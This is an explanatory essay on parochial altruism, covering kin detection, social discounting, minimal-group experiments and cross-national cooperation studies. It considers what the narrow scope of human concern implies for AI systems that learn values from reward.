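# Parochial altruism and the narrow default scope of human moral concern

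## Parochial altruism and the question it raises about learned values

Parochial altruism is the human habit of making sacrifices for members of one's own group while doing less or nothing for outsiders, or harming them. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists study it because humans cooperate readily but also fight wars, and the two may be connected. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces the idea that they evolved together back to Darwin. More recently, the subject has interested researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that act as their makers intend. Human kindness is the best-known case in which a learning process driven by fairly crude rewards produced something that cares about others. How reassuring that is for alignment depends partly on how widely human kindness extends.

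### Whom a person helps

A man has a hundred dollars that he would enjoy spending on himself. His brother's heating has failed, a man across town whom he knows only by sight has lost his job, a stranger abroad needs medicine, and a pig on a nearby farm has an infected leg that a vet could treat for the same money. Helping any of the four would be altruism, which is behaviour that benefits another and leaves the actor worse off. The people he counts as belonging to his own group are his in-group, and the rest are his out-group. Who belongs depends on the comparison, so the man across town is an outsider compared with the brother but an insider compared with the foreigner.

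His scope of concern is the set of beings whose welfare he values for its own sake, together with how much weight he gives each. Helping the townsman only in the hope of a later favour would not show concern in this sense. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) reviewed research with economic games and found it unclear how much people favour insiders because they care more about them, and how much because they expect insiders to behave better. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (2013), people generally trust family more than neighbours and acquaintances, and trust those more than people from other regions, ethnicities and countries. These differences in trust could lead the man to help distant people less even if he cared about them equally.

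A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or a society thinks moral consideration is due. A person may sincerely include pigs in his moral circle without ever spending money to help them.

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, put the weights into a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

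Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of a typical in-group member, and xₒ is that of a typical out-group member. A positive α makes the person altruistic towards the in-group, zero makes them selfish, and a negative α makes them spiteful. A positive γ is called out-group love, zero is out-group neglect, and a negative γ is out-group hate. A person favours the in-group when γ is less than α and is a universalist when the two are equal.

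Suppose, for example, that the man's α is 0.5, his γ is 0.1, and each dollar he gives is worth three to the recipient. Giving the townsman a dollar costs the man 1 and is worth 1.5 to him, so he gives it. Giving the foreigner a dollar is worth only 0.3 to him, so he keeps it, even though he wishes the foreigner well. If his γ were −0.2, he would pay a dollar to destroy more than five of the foreigner's dollars.

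Two weights are a simplification, because the man in the example needs at least four, and they may change. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 Americans to divide money between an insider and an outsider. Each person did this for two of five group pairings, the ones they saw as most and least in conflict. The pairings included Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and people who do and don't eat meat. People favoured the insider more in the high-conflict pairing. The difference was small, but it counts against treating parochialism as one trait that stays fixed across encounters.

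### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

"Parochial altruism" has a loose meaning and a strict one. Loosely, it is altruism confined to the in-group, which requires only in-group favouritism (treating insiders better than outsiders), with or without any wish to hurt the outsiders. The strict meaning adds out-group hostility, which is giving something up or accepting a risk to make outsiders worse off. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* (2015) calls the phrase a catch-all term and then adopts the strict meaning, as does plenty of other work. The man is a parochial altruist in the loose sense if he fixes his brother's heating and forgets the foreigner, but to be one in the strict sense he must also be ready to give something up to see the foreigner suffer.

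Ordinary behaviour often fits both descriptions. A soldier who defends his town helps his neighbours and harms the attackers at once. Punishment can also be ambiguous. *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment* (2019) cites experiments among indigenous language groups in Papua New Guinea, where people punished an unfair division of money more often when the victim came from their own group. They may have acted out of loyalty to the victim rather than ill will towards outsiders, although the same experiments also seemed to show more hostility to outsiders in some contexts.

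To separate the motive to help insiders from the motive to harm outsiders, an experimenter needs to offer a way of helping insiders that harms no one. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008) introduced a game that does this. Each player belongs to one of two groups and receives some money, which the player can keep or contribute to either of two pools. One pool benefits the player's own group. The other does too, but also takes money from the rival group. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, stress that the player's own group does equally well from either pool, so the only reason to choose the harmful one is to hurt the outsiders. In the more than twenty such experiments they count, from the United States, Europe and the Middle East, people repeatedly contributed to the peaceful pool.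 They also contributed to the harmful one, but less, and with more variation between studies.

Böhm and colleagues found a similar pattern in five studies with 1,121 people. At least 51% of responses were universalist and at least 43% were "weakly parochial", which roughly means caring about the insider's money and disregarding the outsider's. At most about 6% were strongly parochial. One of the studies was of the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia whose cross-border fights with other ethnic groups often kill people. Although the outsider in that study came from a specific hostile group, 100 of the 111 participants were only weakly parochial.

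Even so, 54% of the Nyangatom who lived near the border reported involvement in violent conflict in the previous six months. Dividing money between two strangers is a mild test, and it may miss hatred that emerges in a raid. Another possibility, based on the formula, is that neglect is enough to lead to violence. If γ is zero and α is positive, taking cattle from outsiders to feed insiders seems worthwhile whenever the risk is low enough. There is much more evidence for favouritism than for hostility, but favouritism alone can do outsiders a great deal of harm.

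### How a reward becomes a want

The man was not born wanting his brother to be warm. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, offers one account of how such wants arise. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain, not a thing in the world. Cheese is not a reward, but eating it causes reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain. An innate reward is one that the genes provide for. The reward circuitry consists of innate circuits, which Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that mark some experiences as good and others as bad. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, distinguishes this "Steering Subsystem" from a "Learning Subsystem", chiefly the cortex and striatum, which starts life with almost everything still to learn.

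Roughly speaking, when an event makes the innate circuits send out a reward, the brain gives credit to whatever concept was active just before. That concept then seems good, and the person wants it as an end in itself. This learning never stops, so a want fades if it no longer predicts any reward.

On this account, the man learned to want his brother around when he was a small boy. No gene could have specified his brother's face, but his genes could make play, warmth and friendly voices rewarding, and his brother was usually there when those rewards arrived. Concern for his brother requires more than wanting his company. Some reward has to depend on how the brother himself seems to be faring, and Byrnes proposes an innate social reward that does this for people one regards as friends. The foreign stranger had no part in these childhood experiences, though the pig may have if the boy grew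 up on a farm.

This leaves the question of how such primitive circuits can respond to complicated ideas. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He feels shame, even though his brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns a set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes learned concepts as input and predicts what a particular innate circuit is about to do. Once a predictor has learned that a kind of thought tends to come before an innate reaction, the thought alone can set off the reaction.

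Marblestone is sympathetic to this theory but calls its details far from validated. Its best support is indirect. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect complicated machinery if evolution had built a teaching system into the brain. Other theories could also explain that finding. The broader claim, that innate rewards drive much of what people learn to want, does not depend on the Thought Assessors.

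### Two comparisons with training an AI system

Many AI systems learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, a reward function written or trained by its developers scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alignment researchers look to humans for hints about what such a process produces, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

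One comparison treats natural selection as the trainer and the human species as the product. Selection favoured genes that left more descendants, but people use contraception, and few men who know that donating sperm can spread their genes are eager to do it. The usual conclusion is that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. According to Marblestone, this gap opened because a reward for successful reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and social bonds.

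The other comparison is between AI training and human learning within a single lifetime. The brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the developers' reward function, the newborn's brain to the untrained network, and the adult to the finished system. This comparison is the basis of shard theory. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope, describes the theory as a perspective on what the two processes have in common.

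Lifetime learning resembles training by reward more closely than evolution does. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), observes that in a typical animal species death wipes out everything an individual has learned, so only changes to the genome reach the next generation. Selection can therefore adjust the reward circuits and the learning machinery, but not what an individual has learned. Training by reward adjusts the same network that will later act, much as experience adjusts a person's brain. People are therefore a test case for learned values, because every adult has spent years learning from rewards and we can observe what adults ended up caring about.

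This test case has obvious gaps. Human drives operate in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed, and Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in a machine. AI developers can also choose the training data and correct a badly placed reward, which evolution could not do during a person's childhood. Today's language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing and are tuned by reward later. Marblestone concedes that if such systems turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

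### Kind to whom?

Some researchers find the human example encouraging. Cameron Berg (2022), in *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, notes that many safety proposals leave a person in charge of some crucial judgement. He argues that this makes sense only because ordinary people have moral instincts that psychopaths lack. He wants researchers to work out how those instincts operate and build a refined version into AI systems. Young children and even chimpanzees help others who are struggling with a task, which he takes as evidence that these instincts are deep-seated.

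Even if most adults are kind, that description leaves out whom they are kind to. If a man spends a hundred dollars on his brother, his neighbours will think well of him, but foreigners and pigs will be no better off.

The strength of a person's kindness is also an unreliable guide to its breadth. *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 2015) found that people's generosity and trust towards their own group did not help predict how much they favoured it over another. De Dreu and colleagues report that prosocial people are more likely to cooperate parochially. Böhm and colleagues found nearly the reverse in four of their five studies, where people who gave more to insiders also tended to divide money more evenly between insiders and outsiders, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Among the Nyangatom there was no relation.

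Part of this disagreement may come from the measures. Researchers have often calculated bias as the difference between what a person gives an insider and what they give an outsider. A completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so appears impartial, while a more generous person can show a larger difference. Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the participant's own money out of the choice between insider and outsider. That is a reason to lean towards their result, though it comes from only a few populations.

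It is also unclear how much of adults' good behaviour comes from what they want. *Alignment is social* (2025) treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. If social arrangements produce much of this good behaviour, an adult's decency is weaker evidence about the values he learned from reward.

The human case therefore bears on AI through three questions. How narrow is human concern by default, before upbringing, law or argument widens it? Does concern learned in some cases extend to beings who played no part in the learning? And what does either fact show about an AI system, whose rewards and experience are so different? The answer to the last question depends on why human concern is narrow, where it is narrow. If the brain learns faithfully from rewards that mostly concern familiar people, developers might get broader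 concern from an AI system by rewarding concern across a broader range of cases. If the learning itself tends to narrow what the rewards could have taught, broader rewards would not be enough.

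## How concern falls off from kin to strangers

The man with a hundred dollars will most likely spend it on his brother's heating, and evolutionary biologists have a standard explanation of why. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help a relative at the carrier's own expense. The condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

r × b > c

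Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene, inherited from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

Suppose the man will have one fewer child if he helps. Helping his brother satisfies the rule if the brother has more than two extra children as a result, because 1/2 × 2 = 1. A first cousin would need to have more than eight extra children. For a stranger, r is close to zero, so practically no benefit is large enough. Selection can favour helping strangers only through some other mechanism, such as favours returned later.

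The rule can hold even if the man doesn't care about his genes, as long as he has inherited feelings that led his ancestors to help roughly the right people. But *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* points out that an animal can restrict its help to close kin only if it can distinguish them from everyone else.

### How a brain recognises kin

People cannot see one another's genes, so the brain has to rely on cues to recognize kin. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argued that a child could not learn from experience which cues to use, because checking a cue would require already knowing who was related to whom. They concluded that humans must have evolved to use a few cues that reliably indicated kinship among our ancestors.

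They proposed two cues for recognizing siblings. If a child sees her own mother caring for a newborn, the baby is almost certainly her brother or sister. Only older siblings can use this cue, because the younger ones had not been born when the older ones were newborns. Younger siblings have to rely on how many years the two children live together while growing up.

To test this, Lieberman and colleagues asked 154 people aged 16 to 21 about their siblings, covering 287 sibling pairs. Participants reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. When the newborn cue was missing, mostly because the participant was the younger of the two, years of living together predicted help with a correlation of 0.41. When the cue was present, participants reported more help on average, and the number of years made almost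 no difference. The first group reached the second group's level of help only after some 14 to 18 years of living together.

The same two cues, in the same pattern, also predicted how disgusted people were by the idea of sex with the sibling. This result is more persuasive than the link between years together and helpfulness, because long acquaintance makes people fond of each other for many reasons, and ordinary fondness would not obviously produce that disgust. Years spent with a sibling also did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general.

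In Byrnes's account of learned wants, the man came to care about his brother partly because the brother was around when rewards arrived. That account fits the finding that years together matter, but it does not obviously predict that they stop mattering to an older child who saw the baby arrive. Families may therefore involve something more specific than general reward learning. However, these are correlations in people's own reports, and Lieberman and colleagues inferred from family histories who had seen a sibling arrive as a newborn, without asking what anyone remembered.

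### When the cues pick out non-relatives

If the brain responds to cues of kinship, people should sometimes treat non-relatives as kin. Adoptive and step-siblings provide a test, because they know that they are not related by blood. Lieberman and colleagues found that participants who had lived longer with an older step- or adoptive sibling were more helpful, with a correlation of 0.38, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only 22 such pairs. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also concludes that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does.

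Another test comes from unrelated children who grow up together. Anthropologists found that children who shared a communal nursery on an Israeli kibbutz married each other less often. Chinese couples who had grown up in the same household before an arranged marriage had fewer children and more divorces and affairs. This suggests that childhood contact triggered the sexual aversion that siblings normally feel toward each other. The studies are weaker evidence about altruism, which they did not measure.

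People's beliefs about kinship matter too, and for altruism they may matter more than the cues. Lieberman and colleagues emphasise that years together predicted their measures better than beliefs did, which is true for sexual aversion. But in their supplementary analysis of younger siblings' willingness to help older ones, belief about relatedness still predicted help after controlling for years together (a partial correlation of 0.29), while years together predicted it only marginally after controlling for belief (0.12). Knowing that someone is your brother, with everything your culture attaches to the word, seems to account for some of the willingness to help.

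The cues are also rather loose. Hunter-gatherer bands split up and regroup, so a child would have spent some time with cousins and more distant relatives, and Lieberman and colleagues suggest that these people received a weaker version of the same feelings. A brain that judges kinship by years of contact will extend some concern to anyone who is around long enough, related or not. Concern can therefore spread beyond the family, but mainly to familiar people.

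### From friends to near-strangers

Concern does not simply track genetic relatedness. Stewart-Williams (2008), in *Human Beings as Evolved Nepotists*, asked 319 people about the help they had given to a sibling, a friend or a partner. Overall, friends and partners received at least as much help as siblings. A measure of how concern declines therefore needs to start from how close people feel to others, which depends only partly on relatedness.

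Psychologists measure how concern falls off with social distance using a method they call social discounting. A participant imagines a list of the hundred people closest to her, with the closest at number 1. Number 100 may be someone whose face she recognises but whose name she doesn't know. She then chooses between $85 for herself and $75 for, say, person number 20, and makes the same choice with smaller amounts for herself, such as $65 or $55. The amount at which she switches to the generous option is how much she is willing to give up so that number 20 receives $75.

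Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that this amount declines along a particular curve:

v = V / (1 + kN)

V is the value of the reward before any discounting, N is the other person's rank on the list, and v is what the participant will give up. The constant k sets how steeply her generosity falls as N rises. If V is $75 and k is, for illustration, 0.05, she will give up about $71 for the person closest to her, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. Dividing these amounts by $75 gives the weight she puts on each person's money compared with her own, which is 0.95, 0.5 and 0.17 respectively. The previous section's formula used one weight for all insiders and another for all outsiders, whereas here the weight falls gradually with rank and reaches one half at rank 1/k.

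The curve drops quickly over the first few dozen people and then flattens out. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* reports that an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion at every step, fitted Jones and Rachlin's data less well. An exponential curve that also reached $37.50 at the twentieth person would fall to about $2.30 by the hundredth. People instead give near-strangers much less weight than friends, but clearly more than none.

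How steeply generosity falls off varies with upbringing. *What Makes You Generous?* compared Chinese participants who grew up in the countryside with others who grew up in cities. The fitted value of k was about 0.044 for the rural group, so their generosity fell by half at around the 23rd person. For the urban group, k was about 0.074, so generosity fell by half at around the 13th or 14th person.

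Most of these experiments use imaginary money, and people might give differently if the money were real. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to real or imaginary payments. Giving fell with social distance, as expected, and they found only weak evidence that real money changed the measurement.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

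A few people donate a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues gave the discounting task to 21 of these donors and 39 other people. Georgetown University (2017), where Vekaria and Marsh worked, reported that the donors would sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on their list as the others would for the twentieth.

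In the formula, that is what happens if k falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Both columns below are illustrations with V set to $75, not fits to the donors' data.

| Rank on the list | Given up if k = 0.05 | Given up if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | $74.26 |
| 5 | $60.00 | $71.43 |
| 20 | $37.50 | $62.50 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

The two curves hardly differ for the closest person and differ threefold for the most distant one.

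Vekaria and colleagues tested whether donors feel closer to strangers than other people do by having participants place figures for relatives, friends, neighbours and others at various distances from a figure for themselves. Donors and controls placed the figures almost identically, as the psychologist Tobias Kalenscher (2017) explains in a commentary, so the donors valued strangers' welfare more than controls did without feeling closer to them. Kalenscher also notes that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why researchers were interested in them, which may have encouraged generous answers.

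A larger study by Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, found much the same. It tested 217 people who had done something costly or risky for others, along with 58 controls. For people who had given a kidney to a stranger, the estimated k was roughly a quarter of the controls'. Liver donors, humanitarian aid workers and people who had given a kidney to a specific person also had flatter curves. Heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors did not differ reliably from the controls. Because the donors were tested after they had helped, donating a kidney could have changed how they think about strangers.

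Concern for strangers does not seem to come at the expense of family and friends. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues found in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* that people close to altruistic donors were no less satisfied with the relationship and were similarly altruistic. Concern for strangers may be hard to train, though. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) found in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* that ordinary adults who practised a meditation meant to cultivate kindness did not become more generous in the discounting task.

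### Where the curve goes flat for another reason

Nearly all the evidence above comes from students or from people in rich countries. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier discounting studies that used a comparable method and found that 40 of the 43 participant groups were American, university students or both. They then adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia, and ran it with 40 American students for comparison. The stakes were real, worth between half a day's and a full day's wage, and were paid in rice in Bangladesh.

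The American students gave less to people further down their lists, as usual. In the two rural samples, closeness made no detectable difference to giving once Tiokhin and colleagues controlled for relatedness and need. The steepest decline that fits the Indonesian data is less than half as steep as the shallowest that fits the American data. In all three places, whether the recipient was poorer than the giver predicted giving.

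The Bangladeshi result is hard to interpret by itself, because 160 of the 200 villagers gave nothing to anyone. This was not necessarily selfishness, since villagers said in interviews that giving to someone who isn't in need looks like a claim to be superior. But the Indonesians gave a good deal and still did not favour the people they felt closest to.

These villagers may still care about some people more than others. Tiokhin and colleagues asked participants for the twenty closest people outside their household, which left out any spouse, children or parents at home, and the main analysis stopped at the twentieth person. A steep drop between the household and everyone else would not have appeared in the results. There was also a hint that Indonesians gave more to relatives. The study is good evidence that the smooth decline among friends and acquaintances is not a fixed part of human nature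 and that a norm of helping whoever needs it most can override it, but it doesn't show how far such a norm extends.

### What depends on the cost

Outside the laboratory, most help is much smaller than a day's wage. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) is based on about 41 hours of video of everyday life among speakers of eight languages, including Lao, Polish, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The researchers looked for moments when someone needed immediate help, such as someone to pass a knife or take a pot off the fire. They found one every two minutes and seventeen seconds on average.

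People helped in 752 of these cases, declined in 90 and ignored the request in 108. They usually gave a reason for declining but rarely for helping. Cultures differed only a little. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, which may be a polite way of coping with constant demands. Rossi and colleagues found no significant difference between relatives and non-relatives in how often people sought or received help.

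This is compatible with both Hamilton's rule and the discounting curve, because the participants all knew each other and helping took almost no effort. Suppose someone with a k of 0.05 helps whenever the discounted benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit is only a tenth larger than the cost, she will help no one beyond the second person on her list. If it is twice the cost, she will help anyone closer than the twentieth, and if it is ten times the cost, anyone closer than the 180th. Passing a knife takes a second and saves the other person a walk across the kitchen, so she will do it for almost everyone she knows. Her concern still falls with social distance, but requests this small can't reveal it. Family and friends will also be around to return the favour, or to remember a refusal.

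Kinship also matters when helping requires a large sacrifice. According to *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood*, adults say they are more willing to give a kidney or go to jail for their own child than for a niece, a nephew or a friend's child. Somers, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Predicting Costly Altruism Amongst Potential Living Kidney Donors*, studied actual decisions, using questionnaires from 500 potential donors at a transplant centre. Those who went on to donate, instead of withdrawing, were more likely to be related to the recipient and to see the recipient often. Emotional closeness can partly substitute for genetic relatedness. Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri (2009), in *Biologically Costly Altruism Depends on Emotional Closeness*, found that people's most self-sacrificing help depended on how close they felt to the recipient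 when helping step-siblings, but not when helping full or half-siblings.

The ratio of benefit to sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, however. A kidney may save a life, and most donors recover well, so the recipient probably gains many times what the donor gives up. With a k of 0.05, a ratio above six should be enough to make someone help the hundredth person on her list. Yet only a few thousand people in two large countries have donated a kidney to a stranger in two decades. Perhaps concern drops further beyond the hundredth person, or perhaps people refuse very large sacrifices for outsiders whatever the benefit. Many may never have considered donating. Whatever the reason, choices about $75 probably overstate what most people would do for a stranger when the sacrifice is large.

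## Favouring one's own group in experiments

The man with a hundred dollars has several reasons to prefer the townsman to the foreigner. He speaks the townsman's language, may run into him again, and may have heard bad things about foreigners. Any of these could explain his choice even if group membership itself played no part. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to remove all such reasons and see whether any favouritism remained.

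### Groups with nothing behind them

Tajfel planned to start with a baseline of groups so meaningless that nobody would discriminate, and then add factors one at a time until somebody did. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, explains that he aimed to remove earlier contact, conflict and practical interests, leaving only the division into groups.

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments with schoolboys aged 14 and 15. Some boys guessed how many dots were on a screen. Others rated paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky without knowing who had painted which. According to InThinking, which publishes teaching materials, 48 boys rated twelve paintings, and the experimenters then assigned them to groups at random. Each boy learned privately whether he was in the Klee or the Kandinsky group.

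He then sat alone in a cubicle and divided points between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could never give points to himself, and he believed that the points would determine what the other boys earned. He also couldn't divide them however he liked, because he had to choose one column from a printed table. Here is a simplified example:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
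| Boy in his own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy in the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Both boys together | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

Column C is an equal split. Column E gives the insider the most points and also gives the two boys the highest total. A boy who only wanted his group to do well would choose E. Column A gives the insider 12 points fewer than E, so it makes sense only to someone who wants his group to be ahead of the other.

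The condition failed as a baseline because the boys favoured their own group straight away. They also tried to maximise their group's lead over the other, even when this meant giving up other advantages. A single choice can reflect several motives, so researchers now calculate "pull" scores. Ramsey explains in *Group bias and discrimination* that each score compares a discriminatory strategy with a more generous one.

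Column A is a strange choice under the formula from the first section. The boy's own payoff is the same whatever he picks, so only his weights for the insider (α) and the outsider (γ) matter. Each step to the left takes 3 points from the insider and 6 from the outsider, so he prefers it only if γ is below −α/2. If α is 0.5, γ must be below −0.25, which counts as out-group hate under the formula.

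The experiment shows that a label as trivial as a supposed taste for Klee is enough to produce favouritism, but it is much weaker evidence that such a label produces ill will that people would pay to act on. The boy lost nothing by his choice, and he may have treated the points as the score in a contest.

### Identification or expected reciprocity

Everett, Faber and Crockett write in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* that two explanations of this favouritism dominate the field. Social identity theory, which Tajfel went on to develop, holds that people see themselves partly as members of groups, and that they want their groups to compare well with others so that they can feel good about themselves. This is consistent with the behaviour of the boys who gave up points to put their group ahead.

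The rival theory is called bounded generalized reciprocity. On this view, people are generous to members of their own group because they expect generosity in return from the group, though not necessarily from the person they helped. They are also generous because they want to keep a good reputation in the group and avoid being excluded from it.

No boy in Tajfel's experiment could reward himself, but each would receive whatever the others gave him, so self-interest could still have influenced his choices. If a boy in the Klee group expected its members to favour one another, he had a reason to do the same. This could explain why he would give more to an insider, but not why he would prefer column A to column E, because a group whose members all chose A would end up poorer than if they had all chosen E.

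A better test varies whether the partner also knows about the shared membership. A participant learns that her partner is in her group. In one condition, she is told that the partner knows this too, and in the other, that the partner doesn't know which group she belongs to. Her attachment to the group should be equally strong in both conditions, so social identity theory gives no obvious reason for her behaviour to change. But if she favours insiders because of what they might do or think in return, she should favour them less when the partner can't recognise her as an insider.

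Several experiments found more favouritism when both players knew each other's group. So did a large meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. This was *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), which combined experiments in which people could give something up to benefit an insider or an outsider. It covered 212 experiments, according to *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021).

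The overall effect was d = 0.32. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual decisions vary. If the decisions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider will be more generous than a randomly chosen decision about an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. The bias is modest, and many outsiders receive better treatment than many insiders.

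The effect was larger when the players could affect each other. In a dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so the giver can expect nothing back. In this and similar situations, d was only 0.19, compared with 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do. Favouritism was also stronger when players decided at the same time than when they took turns, which makes sense if people use group membership to guess what a partner will do.

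De Dreu and colleagues conclude that this evidence favours reciprocity. They also cite an experiment with adults and children in the United States and Germany. Participants favoured their own minimal group less when the experimenters led them to expect to cooperate with the other group instead of their own. A meaningless label may therefore matter mainly because people take it as a sign of whom they will work with.

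Reciprocity probably can't explain everything, though. There is still a small effect (0.19) in dictator games, where the recipient cannot repay the giver. Some of this may be a habit from ordinary life, where people usually notice generosity, and some may be the favouritism that social identity theory describes.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who identify more strongly with their group also favour it more. De Dreu and colleagues report that strength of identification often fails to predict favouritism in social dilemmas. But *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2024), which used data from 3,236 people in 17 societies, found that people who identified more with their nation favoured compatriots more. This is a correlation, though, and cooperating with compatriots could also strengthen national feeling. The common-knowledge experiments are more persuasive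 because the experimenters controlled what the players knew.

Favouring insiders and treating outsiders badly both create a gap in how people treat the two groups, so researchers need a neutral comparison to tell which is happening. Many use a partner whose group is unknown. Treating insiders better than this partner is favouritism, and treating outsiders worse is derogation. Balliet and colleagues found that favouritism explained the gap. De Dreu and colleagues report that, on average, people are about as unwilling to cooperate with a stranger whose group is unknown as with an outsider.

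### Compatriots and foreigners

Most of these experiments took place in a few countries. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) used the trust game in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*. In this game, one player receives some money and can send part of it to a partner. The experimenters multiply the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. More than 3,000 people played for real money with compatriots, foreigners and partners whose country they did not know. Sometimes their reputation was at stake.

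People trusted compatriots more and returned more to them. In every society, concern for reputation increased trust. Men favoured compatriots more than women did. People who scored as more cooperative on a separate measure cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders. The results did not support three theories, based on poverty, religion and infectious disease, about why some societies might be more parochial than others.

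De Dreu points out in *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations* that, in these results, players trusted partners of unknown nationality even less than known foreigners. The analysis compared compatriots with foreigners and unknown partners combined, so it did not establish that people trusted compatriots more than foreigners. De Dreu suggests that any detail about a partner, even an uninformative one, makes the partner seem more like an individual and so easier to trust. If so, much of the apparent favouritism was a reluctance to trust someone the players knew nothing about.

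The 42-nation study that Romano, Sutter and colleagues ran in December 2018 was much larger, with 18,411 participants. Each participant made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, every time with a new partner. Each player started with 10 units of money and could give any number of them to the other, who received double. If both gave everything, both ended up with 20 units, and if both kept everything, both had 10. But each unit a player gave away left her one unit poorer, whatever her partner did.

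The partner was again a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. Half the decisions were private. For the other half, the researchers told participants that their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. The money was imaginary in most countries, with each unit standing for two and a half minutes' pay at the national average wage. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly chose some participants to play for real money, and this made no detectable difference.

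Participants gave away about 41% of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots. The overall effect size for this bias was d = 0.22, with national estimates from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and the bias was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Like the earlier study, this one calculated its main figure by comparing giving to compatriots with giving to foreigners and unidentified partners combined. De Dreu's objection therefore applies here too, because the figure does not measure how much less people gave to foreigners specifically.

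The results on reputation fit poorly with reciprocity theory. If people favour members of their own group to earn a good reputation within it, they should do so mainly when others can see. Participants gave more in public, but they gave more to everyone, and their favouritism was about the same as in private. The results on expectations fit the theory better. Participants expected compatriots to be more generous, and those who expected this more strongly favoured compatriots more. A partner's generosity did not change the cost of giving, so these expectations probably mattered because many people are willing to cooperate only with someone they expect to do the same.

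### How much it varies

In the 42-nation data, favouritism varied much more within countries than between them, with a standard deviation of 1.25 among people in the same nation and 0.13 among nations. The rule of law, religiosity and the prevalence of disease did not predict which nations were more parochial. The amount people gave to partners in general did vary by country, from about 34% of their units in Japan to 49% in Bolivia.

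Other work suggests that societies differ more than this. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, populations differ reliably in how much people favour family, friends and community members over strangers. Both findings could be correct, because someone who strongly favours her cousins over strangers need not strongly favour compatriots over foreigners. Romano and colleagues also note that earlier studies of less industrialised societies found more variation but used different games. Their own participants came from online survey panels, which may leave out the people who differ most.

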